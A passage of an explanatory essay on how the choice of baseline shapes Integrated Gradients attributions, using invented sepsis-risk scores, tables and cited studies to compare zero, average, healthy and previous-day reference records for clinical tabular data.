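# What the baseline means in Integrated Gradients, and how to choose one for medical data

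## How Integrated Gradients works and where the baseline enters

Integrated Gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. Suppose a model reads a hospital record and returns a risk of sepsis. IG compares the patient's record with a second input, called the baseline, which the developer chooses. It then divides the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs among the input features, such as lactate, age and heart rate. Each feature's share is a signed number called its attribution. Two developers who explain the same prediction with different baselines will usually get different attributions, even if neither has made a mistake.

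In IG, "baseline" means the reference input. It does not mean a patient's first visit, as it often does in medicine, or a simple model used for comparison, as it often does in machine learning.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) gave Integrated Gradients its standard form in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method doesn't require changing or retraining the model, only repeated calls to the gradient routine that deep-learning libraries already contain.

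### Gradients and saturation

IG treats a model as a function $F$ that takes a list of numbers $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ and returns one number. If $F$ is differentiable, the partial derivative $\partial F/\partial x_i$ at a point is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. The gradient is the list of these partial derivatives. In a linear model, each feature's partial derivative is its coefficient, which is the same for every patient, and people have long inspected coefficients to see what drives a prediction. A natural first attempt with a neural network is to compute the gradient at the patient's record and look for the largest entries.

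Gradients understate a feature's contribution when the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so it assigns the feature no credit, even though moving the feature from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

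This flattening is called saturation, and even partial saturation can make the gradient misleading. In a smooth example from *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), the output rises by 0.993 between baseline and input, but the gradient at the input is only 0.034. Similarly, a sepsis model that already returns 0.99 for a patient with a lactate of 9 mmol/L would hardly change its output if the lactate were 9.1, and the gradient at that input measures only the effect of such small changes.

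Real networks do saturate. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), a forerunner to the 2017 paper, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan scaled thirty random photographs from black to full brightness and tracked the output of a large image classifier. The score for the winning class flattened for every image, and for most it did so by about a fifth of full brightness. The researchers also examined a photograph that the network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. The pixels with the largest gradients lay mostly to the left of the camera and above it. Blacking out those regions raised the score slightly, to 0.9966, so the classification did not need the pixels there, despite their large gradients.

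### The formula

IG's remedy is to collect gradients all the way from the baseline to the input, so that the steep part of the climb counts too. Write $x$ for the patient's record and $x'$ for the baseline. The attribution to feature $i$ is

$$IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) \times \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

The expression $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ describes a straight line from the baseline, at $\alpha = 0$, to the patient's record, at $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ it is an invented record in which every feature is midway between its baseline value and the patient's value. The integral is the average of the model's slope with respect to feature $i$ over all the records on this line. The attribution is this average slope multiplied by the factor in front of the integral, which is the difference between the patient's value for feature $i$ and the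 baseline value.

On the flat-topped curve above, with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, the distance is 2, and the feature receives its full credit of 1. (Software replaces the integral with a sum, typically over 20 to 300 points, at the price of some numerical error.)

The baseline determines how far each feature moves, where the model's slopes are evaluated, and the total that is divided among the features. To illustrate, consider a toy risk score that is the product of two measurements, $F = ab$, and a patient with $a = 4$ and $b = 3$, whose score is 12. With baseline values $a'$ and $b'$, the attribution is $(a - a')(b + b')/2$ for the first measurement and $(b - b')(a + a')/2$ for the second.

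| Baseline $(a', b')$ | Score at the baseline | Attribution to $a$ | Attribution to $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| (4, 1) | 4 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| (2, 4) | 8 | 7 | −3 | 4 |

With the baseline (4, 1), measurement $a$ gets zero attribution because the patient's value equals the baseline's, even though the score still depends on $a$ as it did before. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) describes the same effect in images. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel gets zero attribution, even when those pixels are part of the object, as in a picture of a blackbird.

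Between the first two rows, measurement $b$'s distance from its baseline value shrinks from 3 to 2, yet its attribution grows from 6 to 8. The attribution grows because changing the baseline moved the line to a region where the score is steeper in $b$. The slope of the score in $b$ equals $a$, which climbs from 0 to 4 along the line from (0, 0), averaging 2, but stays at 4 along the line from (4, 1).

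In the last row, the attribution for $b$ is negative because the patient's value of 3 is below the baseline's 4. The patient and the model are the same in all three rows, so the change in baseline alone changes the leading feature and the sign of $b$'s attribution.

### Why the attributions add up

In each row the two attributions sum to the patient's score minus the baseline's. This property is completeness, and it holds for any number of features. To prove it, follow the output along the line by defining

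$$g(\alpha) = F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

so that $g(0) = F(x')$ and $g(1) = F(x)$. By the chain rule, the rate at which $g$ changes is the sum over features of the slope in each feature times the speed at which that feature moves, and feature $i$ moves at the constant speed $x_i - x'_i$:

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,(x_i - x'_i)$$

Integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the right, each term of the sum becomes $IG_i$. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives $g(1) - g(0)$. Hence

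$$\sum_i IG_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness gives the attributions a unit and a sign. If the output is a probability, an attribution of +0.2 means that the method credits the feature with 20 percentage points of the rise from baseline to patient. Resetting only that feature to its baseline value may change the output by a different amount. In the toy score with baseline (0, 0), for example, $b$'s attribution is 6, but setting $b$ to 0 lowers the score from 12 to 0.

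The proof in the 2017 paper assumes that $F$ is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, which is slightly too weak. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, note that the fundamental theorem of calculus can fail under that condition. They repair the proof by requiring $F$ to have a bounded slope (Lipschitz continuity) and to be differentiable at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. Ordinary networks meet the first requirement on any limited range of inputs, but the second can fail. For $F = \max(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the two features are equal along the whole line, so $F$ is not differentiable there and IG is undefined. Moving the baseline to (0, 0.1) gives all of the credit, 0.9, to $x_2$, while moving it to (0.1, 0) gives it all to $x_1$. The example is contrived, but similar problems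 could arise with features that a model treats as interchangeable.

### Logit or probability

A classifier usually computes a raw score, the logit, and then converts it to a probability. Either can serve as $F$. If $F$ is the probability, the attributions sum to the difference in probability between the patient and the baseline. In a two-class model the logit is the logarithm of the odds, so logit attributions sum to the difference in log-odds, and a feature with an attribution of 0.7 accounts for roughly a doubling of the odds.

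For logistic regression, explaining the probability instead of the logit changes only the scale of the attributions. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) includes a closed form for the attributions of any model that applies a single curve to a weighted sum of its inputs. It follows that each probability attribution is the matching logit attribution times a common factor. Suppose the logit rises from −3 at the baseline to 1 for the patient, with 3 units of the rise attributed to lactate and 1 to age. The probability then rises from 0.047 to 0.731, and splitting that rise three to one gives 0.513 for lactate and 0.171 for age.

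This is not guaranteed for a deep network. By the chain rule, the slope of the probability $p$ in any feature is the slope of the logit multiplied by $p(1 - p)$. That factor is 0.25 where the model is undecided and about 0.01 where $p$ is 0.99. Probability attributions therefore depend mostly on the part of the line where the prediction changes from one class to the other, whereas logit attributions weight the whole line evenly. If one feature matters near that change and another matters later, the two versions can rank them differently. Logits can saturate too. Sundararajan and colleagues found that the scores before the squashing step also flattened in the image classifier they studied in 2016.

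A model with several classes turns its class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies with the input. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two networks can therefore agree on every probability near a given input and still have very different gradients in their raw scores. This can't happen in a two-class model with one logit, because the probability determines the logit.

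Experiments have not settled whether it is better to explain logits or probabilities. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), a variant of IG did worse on logits than on probabilities in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which uses image models with planted triggers, reports that methods that integrate gradients did better on logits, with a gap that narrows as the number of classes grows. Both papers tested image classifiers and scored the explanations differently, so neither result is much of a guide for a model of patient records. A clinical team can choose based on whether its readers think in odds or in percentage points, and state which output it explained.

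### The advice of 2017

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended checking that the model's output at the baseline, $F(x')$, is close to zero. By completeness, the attributions then sum to roughly $F(x)$, so one can read them as dividing the prediction among the input features without mentioning the baseline.

They did not think a near-zero output was enough, so they also asked that the baseline convey a complete absence of signal. Otherwise, someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until the network's score for "elephant" fell to zero. That image would meet the first condition but leave its own artefacts in the explanation. For images they chose a black picture. They granted that random noise would also qualify, but preferred black because it can show edges more cleanly. For text they replaced each word's embedding, the list of numbers by which a network represents a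 word, with a vector of zeros. No real word has that embedding, but they argued that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a zero vector is the limiting case of an unimportant word.

One of their test cases was a network that grades diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) from photographs of the eye. With a black baseline, the attributions were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions, negative in the interior and positive around the rim, and the researchers concluded that the network focuses on lesion boundaries. That may well be right, but each pixel's distance from a black baseline is just its brightness, so the map shows how the grade changes as the retina brightens from black. A healthy retina as the baseline could have produced a different pattern.

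The near-zero rule also depends on which output it is applied to. The 2017 paper defines $F$ as a function whose output lies between 0 and 1, such as a probability. In a network with a thousand classes, a probability near zero for "camera" rules out only one class. In a two-class disease model, a probability near zero is a confident prediction of no disease, while a logit of zero corresponds to a probability of one half. A developer who applies the rule to the probability will therefore pick a very different baseline from one who applies it to the logit.

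### What the axioms settle

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan could not find an experiment that separated a bad explanation from a badly behaved model, so their 2017 paper argued for IG from axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should have. Sensitivity requires that if the input and the baseline differ in a single feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets non-zero credit. Implementation invariance requires that two networks that return the same output for every input get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. The plain gradient fails sensitivity, as the flat-topped curve shows. IG satisfies it because features that match the baseline get zero credit, so by completeness the one feature that differs gets credit for the whole difference in output. IG also satisfies implementation invariance because its formula uses only the gradients of $F$.

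The paper also claimed that IG is unique, but later analysis found both steps of its argument flawed. The first step was that only path methods, which accumulate gradients along a route from the baseline to the input, satisfy a short list of axioms. The second was that, among path methods, only the one that follows a straight line treats interchangeable features alike.

The claim about path methods was based on an economics theorem about sharing the cost of a joint project. The theorem assumes that extra demand never lowers the total cost and that nobody pays a negative share, but a network's output can fall as a feature rises. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem does not hold without these restrictions, because paths that double back also satisfy the listed axioms. They restored the result for averages over paths that never double back by adding an axiom called non-decreasing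 positivity, under which no feature may receive negative credit if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output.

Lerma and Lucas observed that the symmetry requirement applies only when the two interchangeable features have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. They constructed a route that is straight in those cases and curved in others, and it also satisfies the requirement. They still saw no reason to prefer this route to the straight line.

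*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) rigorously proves IG's uniqueness from each of four different sets of axioms. One set applies to methods that follow a single path from the baseline to the input without doubling back, and it combines symmetry with invariance to units. If a hospital converts glucose from mg/dL to mmol/L in the patient's record, the baseline and the model, the attributions must stay the same. Another set requires, among other things, that if the model is everywhere at least as steep in one feature as in another, the first feature gets at least as much credit per unit of distance from the baseline.

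A third set of axioms starts from simple products. For example, if the output is $(x_1 - x'_1)^{100}(x_2 - x'_2)$ and both features are 2 units above the baseline, IG gives $x_1$ 100/101 of the credit, in line with its exponent. The Shapley value, which switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every order, splits the credit equally. The remaining set uses a proportionality axiom, which its authors concede looks more natural for sharing costs than for explaining models.

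How strongly this supports using IG depends on whether one wants those axioms. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), IG gives all the credit to $x_1$, the feature that limits the output, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves called a preference between the two "somewhat subjective". Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists.

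The theorems don't help with choosing a baseline. In the definitions that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use, the baseline is an argument that the user supplies along with the input and the model, and completeness holds for any baseline. All three rows of the toy risk score table satisfy every axiom in this section.

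## Stating the comparison an explanation should answer

By completeness, IG attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline. They therefore explain why the model produced this output rather than the baseline's, so choosing a baseline means choosing the comparison. The axioms don't determine that choice, so someone must state what the patient is being compared with before anyone can interpret the attributions.

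Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Carefully choose the baseline*, show that even a linear model requires a choice of baseline. In the model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, feature $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$ relative to a baseline $x'$. The seemingly obvious answer, $w_i x_i$, is correct only for a baseline in which every feature is zero.

Multiplying a coefficient by a feature's value implicitly uses the zero point of the measurement scale as the baseline. Suppose a linear score rises by 0.5 for every degree of body temperature. For a patient at 39 °C, the coefficient times the value is 19.5. If the hospital switches to kelvin and adjusts the model's constant term to keep its predictions the same, the contribution becomes about 156, because zero is a different temperature on the new scale. If we use a normal temperature of 37 °C as the baseline instead, the contribution is 1 on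 either scale.

### One patient, four comparisons

An invented risk score shows how much can depend on the comparison. Let $L$ be blood lactate in mmol/L and $M$ be mean arterial pressure in mmHg (the average blood pressure over a heartbeat), and let

$$F = 4 + L - 0.06M - 0.005LM$$

with higher values meaning greater risk. The coefficients come from no real data. The patient has a lactate of 4, which is high, and a pressure of 60, which is low, so $F = 4 + 4 - 3.6 - 1.2 = 3.2$.

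IG can treat the terms one at a time and add up the results. The term $L$ gives lactate $L - L'$, and the term $-0.06M$ gives pressure $-0.06(M - M')$. The product $LM$ splits like the toy score $ab$. Its slope in $L$ is $M$, and along the straight line $M$ moves at constant speed from the baseline value to the patient's, so its average is the midpoint:

$$\int_0^1 \big[M' + \alpha(M - M')\big]\, d\alpha = \frac{M + M'}{2}$$

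The product therefore gives lactate $(L - L')(M + M')/2$ and, by the same argument, gives pressure $(M - M')(L + L')/2$. Multiplying these shares by −0.005 and adding the linear terms gives

$$IG_L = (L - L')\left[1 - 0.005\,\frac{M + M'}{2}\right]$$

$$IG_M = -(M - M')\left[0.06 + 0.005\,\frac{L + L'}{2}\right]$$

| Baseline $(L', M')$ | Score at the baseline | Lactate | Pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
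| All zeros (0, 0) | 4 | +3.4 | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| Average intensive-care patient (2, 75) | 0.75 | +1.325 | +1.125 | +2.45 |
| Healthy person (1, 90) | −0.85 | +1.875 | +2.175 | +4.05 |
| Same pressure as the patient (1, 60) | 1.1 | +2.1 | 0 | +2.1 |

The score falls as pressure rises, whatever the lactate, so the sign of pressure's attribution depends only on whether the baseline pressure is above or below the patient's 60. With the all-zero baseline it is below, and pressure gets an attribution of −4.2. A clinician who sees that number without the baseline would probably conclude that the model treats a pressure of 60 as reassuring, which is true compared with a pressure of zero. The score at (0, 0) is 4, higher than the patient's own. The attributions therefore explain why this patient is at lower risk than somebody with no circulation, a question few clinicians will have had.

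Lactate has the larger attribution when the baseline is the average intensive-care patient, but pressure does when the baseline is the healthy person. The average slopes barely change between these baselines, from 0.66 to 0.63 for lactate and from −0.075 to −0.073 for pressure. The order changes because lactate's distance from its baseline value grows only from 2 to 3, while pressure's doubles from 15 to 30. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) warn that a variable may look important simply because it lies furthest from the chosen baseline.

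With the baseline (1, 60), pressure gets exactly zero whatever the model, as $a$ did in the toy score, because patient and baseline share the value 60. Pressure still affects the score through lactate. Each extra unit of lactate adds 0.7 to the score at a pressure of 60, but only 0.55 at 90. The rise in lactate from 1 to 4 therefore adds 2.1 for this patient and would add 1.65 for someone with a pressure of 90. IG attributes the full 2.1 to lactate, including the extra 0.45 due to the lower pressure, because lactate is the only feature that differs from the baseline.

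Preprocessing can change the comparison without anyone noticing. Developers often standardise the inputs by subtracting each feature's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. As Higgs and colleagues point out, an input of zeros then stands for the mean state. If the mean patient is (2, 75), a baseline of zeros gives pressure an attribution of +1.125 in a standardised version of the invented score, compared with −4.2 in the original.

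### The same dependence in a trained network

Mamalakis and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on a neural network trained with 80 simulations of the climate from 1850 to 2100. Given one simulation's map of surface temperatures for a year, with 10,512 grid cells, the network estimated that year's global mean temperature, averaged over all the simulations. To do this well, it had to pick out the warming common to all the simulations and disregard chance fluctuations such as El Niño. The researchers then used four baselines to explain one prediction, 15.4 °C for a map of 2022.

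The network returned almost 0 °C for a baseline of zeros, so the attributions had to account for more than 15 degrees. Most of the credit went to the band between 55°S and 55°N, which holds much of the planet's heat. The average map for 1850–1880 gave an output of 14.1 °C. With that map as the baseline, the credit moved to the Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas and the midlatitude oceans. The Himalayas had not stood out with the zero baseline.

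With a map of 2025 as the baseline, the baseline output was 15.7 °C, so the attributions were small and summed to −0.3 °C. With the average map for 2070–2100, the baseline output was 18 °C and most of the globe had negative attributions. The signs depend on the baseline because 2022 is warm compared with the nineteenth century but cool compared with the late twenty-first.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values for neural networks, and got almost identical maps when they used the same baselines. In this experiment, changing the baseline affected the maps far more than changing the method did. The researchers suspect that the agreement between methods is partly due to their simple network and nearly linear task, so the two methods may agree less closely elsewhere.

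### Clinical questions and baselines that fit them

Mamalakis and colleagues paired each of their baselines with a scientific question of the form "why this, as opposed to that?". Hospital staff also ask different questions about the same prediction. An emergency physician meeting a patient for the first time may want to know how that patient differs from a healthy person. A baseline record of normal values, such as (1, 90), fits that question. It credits every abnormal finding that moves the score, including those that most of the hospital's patients share.

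A doctor deciding which patient on an intensive-care ward to see first has a different question: why is this score higher than usual for the ward? The average patient, (2, 75), is closer to what that doctor needs. Many of the ward's patients have a somewhat raised lactate, so a raised lactate earns less credit than it does beside a healthy person. That is reasonable, since it does little to tell the patients apart. It also means that the explanation depends on the ward. On a surgical ward where the usual lactate is 1, the same patient would get more credit for lactate, with no change in her condition or in the model. (One average record is a crude stand-in for a ward, and averaging attributions over many real patients is an alternative.)

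On a morning round, doctors often want to know what has changed since yesterday, so the patient's record from the day before can serve as the baseline. If yesterday's lactate was 1 and the pressure was already 60, lactate gets the whole 2.1 rise in the model's output and pressure gets zero. The zero is correct for this question because the pressure hasn't changed, but it would mislead a doctor deciding what to treat, because the pressure is too low on both days. A long-standing diagnosis would also get zero, however much it adds to the patient's risk.

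An auditor might want to know what the record contributes compared with no information at all, which is the hardest comparison to turn into numbers. Zeros don't work for lactate and pressure, as the table shows. A neutral output, such as a logit of zero, doesn't quite represent having no information either, because it corresponds to a risk of 50%. If 5% of the patients on a ward develop sepsis, a doctor who knows nothing about a particular patient should put the risk at 5%.

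Specifying the baseline's output also leaves its input undecided. Suppose the auditor takes a score of zero as neutral. In the invented example, the baselines (0.8, 75) and (4, 100) both have a score of zero, so both sets of attributions sum to 3.2. With (0.8, 75), lactate gets 2.12 and pressure gets 1.08. With (4, 100), lactate gets 0 and pressure gets 3.2.

These pairings follow from the formula, but finding out how clinicians read such explanations would require experiments with them.

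### The baseline as absence

Researchers have two main ideas of what a baseline is for, and the older is that it represents the absence of information. Sundararajan and colleagues reasoned that people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. A neural network can't run without a feature, because it needs a number in every input slot, so they proposed using a single baseline input to model the absence. They held that most deep networks have a natural baseline at which the prediction is neutral. This idea is appealing because, if the baseline really carries no information, the explanation concerns the patient alone and nobody has to argue about the comparison.

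Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) call this idea missingness in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. They trace the difficulty to IG's origins in game theory. In a cooperative game, a player is either in a coalition or out of it, so the value of the coalition without that player is well defined, but there is no equivalent way to leave out a blood sugar measurement.

Their medical example is a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A baseline of zero is meant to represent a missing measurement, but the model treats it as a sign that the patient's life is in danger. A true blood sugar of zero would be fatal, yet its attribution would be zero because it matches the baseline. The attribution for a low but non-zero value could be even more misleading. If the model's predicted risk falls as blood sugar rises from zero, IG would show the low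 value as reducing the patient's risk, just as it did for pressure in the invented score.

Four kinds of baseline each had a drawback when tested on photographs with a network that recognises a thousand kinds of object. Every plain-coloured baseline hid the parts of the object that shared its colour. Setting each pixel as far as possible from its value in the photograph avoids this, but the resulting image carries a lot of information about the original, so it represents absence poorly. Blurring the photograph seems a more natural way to remove information, but it favours fine detail over smooth areas, which blurring barely changes. An image of random noise matches some of the photograph's pixels by chance and hides those.

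Sturmfels and colleagues also tested the baselines by removing the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 images and measuring how far the network's score fell. But a removed pixel has to be replaced with something, so the test also depends on a choice of what counts as a missing pixel. The blurred baseline did particularly well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

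Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, where they trained networks on 2,400 photographs to tell melanoma from two kinds of benign skin lesion. They noted that a black baseline is common for retinal photographs but rejected it for skin, because black is strongly associated with melanoma. A dark pixel lies close to a black baseline, so the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is small and the lesion gets little credit. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, with the lesion at 0.2 and the surrounding healthy skin at 0.7. If the model's average slope is the same for both, a pixel of healthy skin gets 3.5 times the credit of a pixel in the lesion.

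They argue against a black baseline from the Integrated Gradients formula. They published attribution maps for two kinds of noise baseline but none for a black one, so we don't know how much of a lesion a black baseline would have hidden in their networks. The argument is conclusive for truly black pixels, which always get zero attribution with a black baseline. It is weaker for brown pixels, because a large gradient can make up for a small difference from the baseline.

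A noise baseline improves on a black one because it doesn't systematically miss dark colours. But a dermatologist is unlikely to wonder why a mole looks more like melanoma than random noise does. The same patch of skin without the lesion would be closer to the comparison a dermatologist has in mind.

### The baseline as a contrast

Two preprints from 2026 argue for a newer idea, that a baseline is one side of an explicit contrast and doesn't need to be empty. Higgs and colleagues see it as an advantage of IG that its explicit baseline defines the question the explanation answers. They demonstrate this on the Lorenz system, three equations from 1963 describing a chaotic flow whose states trace out two lobes. They trained a network to forecast the system a short time ahead, then explained its forecasts with two baselines.

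With the system's average state as the baseline, the importance of the inputs looked roughly symmetrical across the two lobes. When the baseline was changed to an extreme state at the far edge of the left lobe, importance dropped almost to zero for states near that edge and grew towards the right lobe. In the paper's words, "Neither picture is wrong", since the network and the method stayed the same and only the baseline, and therefore the question being answered, changed.

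In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) compare an explanation to the speed of a car, which means nothing without a reference such as the road. In their account, IG explains the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, and users may choose whichever baseline suits their needs. They reject the 2017 advice to look for a baseline whose output is near zero.

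Cui and Fan's main example is DETR, a network that finds objects in photographs and returns a class score and box coordinates for each. An entirely black photograph doesn't bring these outputs to zero. It is also impractical to work backwards from a desired output to an image that produces it. Cui and Fan therefore fix the baseline input first and accept whatever output follows. They think the rule that a baseline's output should be near zero looked sound in 2017 because softmax pushes most class scores close to zero anyway.

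Their experiments are more cautious than their principle. They all use an all-zero baseline, defended on the grounds that people and models both perceive images relative to black. That argument may work for photographs, but there is no similar argument for lactate. They also judge explanations by "attribution error", the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in outputs. Completeness makes that gap zero for any baseline, apart from numerical error, so the measure can test the accuracy of the IG computation but not the choice of baseline.

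The two ideas overlap, because "compared with knowing nothing" is itself a contrast, but they differ on whether it should be the default. Mamalakis and colleagues favour choosing among several baselines for a model that predicts a quantity. They argue that a single uninformative baseline should be enough for a classifier, because the classes already provide the alternatives to compare against.

That argument is less convincing for clinical classifiers. The classes fix a contrast between outputs, such as sepsis rather than no sepsis, but they don't determine whether to compare today's record with yesterday's or with a healthy person's. Suppose an alarm sounds whenever the invented score exceeds 2. The model now has two classes, but the four baselines still give four different explanations of why the alarm sounded for this patient. The all-zero baseline would itself have set off the alarm.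 Clinicians also often use a predicted risk as a number, to rank patients or follow a trend. That use is closer to the tasks for which Mamalakis and colleagues recommend several baselines.

For laboratory values and vital signs, an explicit contrast seems the better default because few of these measurements have a value that means "unknown". Absence is easier to justify as the baseline when developers have trained the model on records that include a "not measured" code, since the baseline then resembles some of the training data.

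### Whether the choice makes IG arbitrary

Pressure's attribution can be −4.2, 0 or +2.175 for the same patient and the same model, depending on the baseline. Stating the comparison explicitly answers much of the objection that the attribution therefore reflects the analyst's choice more than the model. Any two analysts who compare the patient with (1, 90) will get +1.875 for lactate and +2.175 for pressure. An analyst who gets −4.2 for pressure used a different baseline and answered a different question, so the results don't conflict.

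Switching to another attribution method wouldn't remove the dependence on a baseline. For the invented score, the Shapley value gives exactly the same attributions as IG for each of the four baselines. Some methods seem to use no baseline but have one built in. Higgs and colleagues give the example of multiplying each input by its gradient, which implicitly compares the input with zeros.

The plain gradient has no baseline. For this patient it is 0.7 per mmol/L of lactate and −0.08 per mmHg of pressure. A doctor can use these values to estimate how the score would respond to a small change in either measurement, but they don't divide up the difference between this patient's score and anyone else's.

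Higgs and colleagues also checked the network's attributions against a calculation that didn't use the network. They knew the Lorenz equations exactly, so they could apply each method's formula directly to the equations. For most methods, the sizes of the network's attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the calculation that matched the method. When they paired methods with calculations built for a different kind of explanation, the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. This suggests that each kind of explanation has a definite answer that a well-trained network can reproduce. The check can't show which kind of explanation is worth asking for, because the matching calculation uses the same formula as the method being tested.

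A harder part of the objection is that an ordinary description such as "a healthy person" fits more than one record. A pressure of 85 is as healthy as a pressure of 90, but with the baseline (1, 85) lactate gets +1.91 and pressure +1.81, so lactate has the larger attribution instead of pressure. The order switches at a baseline pressure of 86.25. A statement that low pressure was the main reason for the high score would therefore depend on a few mmHg in the definition of healthy. The signs are less sensitive, since both attributions stay positive for any baseline with a lactate below 4 and a normal pressure. An analyst can find this out by trying several reasonable versions of the same comparison, and can then report only the findings that hold in all of them.

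Analysts can also steer the result through their choice of baseline. To show that the model relies mainly on lactate, they can use the average intensive-care patient; to emphasize pressure instead, they can use the healthy person with a pressure of 90. Both baselines are defensible, so a reader who sees only the finished chart cannot detect the steering. Analysts can prevent this by writing down the question and the baseline before computing any attributions. Writing these down also helps when a team compares IG with another method. As Mamalakis and colleagues point out, both methods need the same baseline, or the effect of asking different questions will look like a disagreement between the methods.

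## Choosing one reference patient for tabular records

A table of patient data has one row per patient and one column per feature, such as lactate, age or sex. The simplest baseline is one more row, so the developer has to choose a number for every column. The usual candidates are all zeros, the average or median patient, the average healthy person, and a real patient. Some researchers instead look for a row for which the model gives two classes roughly equal probabilities.

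### What a row of zeros stands for

Zero is a common default. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for explanation methods, uses a zero baseline unless otherwise specified because people typically consider it neutral. In raw units, zero makes sense for counts such as previous admissions, where it means none, but not for lactate or blood pressure, as the last section showed. Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) raise the same objection in genomics in *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*. For example, an exon, which is a segment of a gene, has no biological meaning if its length is zero.

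Zero stands for the mean after standardisation, but it has other meanings when the inputs are rescaled in other ways. Suppose the training data consist of nine patients with lactates of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8, 2.2 and 12 mmol/L. A new patient has a lactate of 2.4, higher than eight of the nine, and the model's score rises by 0.7 for each extra mmol/L. The table shows the effect of a baseline of zero when the developer rescales lactate in different ways and adjusts the model to keep its predictions the same.

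| Preprocessing | Lactate that zero stands for | Attribution to a lactate of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +1.68 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the standard deviation | 2.56 | −0.11 |
| Take the logarithm, then standardise as above | 1.69 | +0.50 |
| Subtract the median, divide by the interquartile range | 1.3 | +0.77 |
| Rescale so that the lowest value is 0 and the highest is 1 | 0.9 | +1.05 |

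After standardisation, the attribution is negative even though only one of the nine patients had a higher lactate, because that patient's value of 12 pulls the mean up to 2.56. Many laboratory values have a long upper tail, so a mean baseline can make a moderately raised result look reassuring.

Taking logarithms first reduces the problem, because zero then stands for the geometric mean. It also changes the path, since the midpoint between lactates of 1 and 4 is 2 on a logarithmic scale instead of 2.5. If lactate interacts with other features, the attributions can therefore change even when the baseline patient stays the same.

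### The average patient and the median patient

When inputs are standardised, a baseline of zeros represents the average patient, which a reader can easily miss. In *Vision-based Deep Learning Analysis of Unordered Biomedical Tabular Datasets*, Mostafa, Massoud and colleagues (2026) used IG to find the genes behind a network's predictions, including predictions of cancer from RNA in blood. They give the baseline as the zero vector and say separately that they standardised all tabular inputs. Each explanation therefore compares a person with the average of the data used for standardisation. For the cancer predictions, that average combines healthy people and people with various cancers.

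The average patient is a natural baseline for explaining why a patient's score is unusual, provided the training data resemble the patients the reader has in mind. Often they don't, because developers rebalance the data when a disease is rare. Suppose lactate averages 4 in patients with sepsis and 1.5 in other patients. If 5% of patients have sepsis, the overall mean is 1.63. If the developer rebalances the data so that half have sepsis, the mean is 2.75. A lactate of 2.4 is above the first mean and below the second, so its attribution changes sign. The developer can avoid this by computing the baseline from the hospital's actual mix of patients, even if the model was trained on a different mix.

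The median is less sensitive to extreme values. In the nine-patient example, it would still be 1.3 if the highest lactate were 20 instead of 12. The median also represents the same patient whether or not the developer takes logarithms. For a yes-or-no column such as a diagnosis, the median is "no" when fewer than half the patients have the diagnosis, which is easier to interpret than a diagnosis of 0.08.

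Medians taken column by column can be inconsistent with one another. For example, three patients might have blood pressures of 110/80, 130/70 and 140/100, in a table that also lists pulse pressure, the difference between the two numbers. Their pulse pressures are 30, 60 and 40, so the median is 40, but the median blood pressure is 130/80, which implies a pulse pressure of 50. Means always preserve sums and differences, but they can break other relationships, such as the one between height, weight and body mass index.

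### Categories

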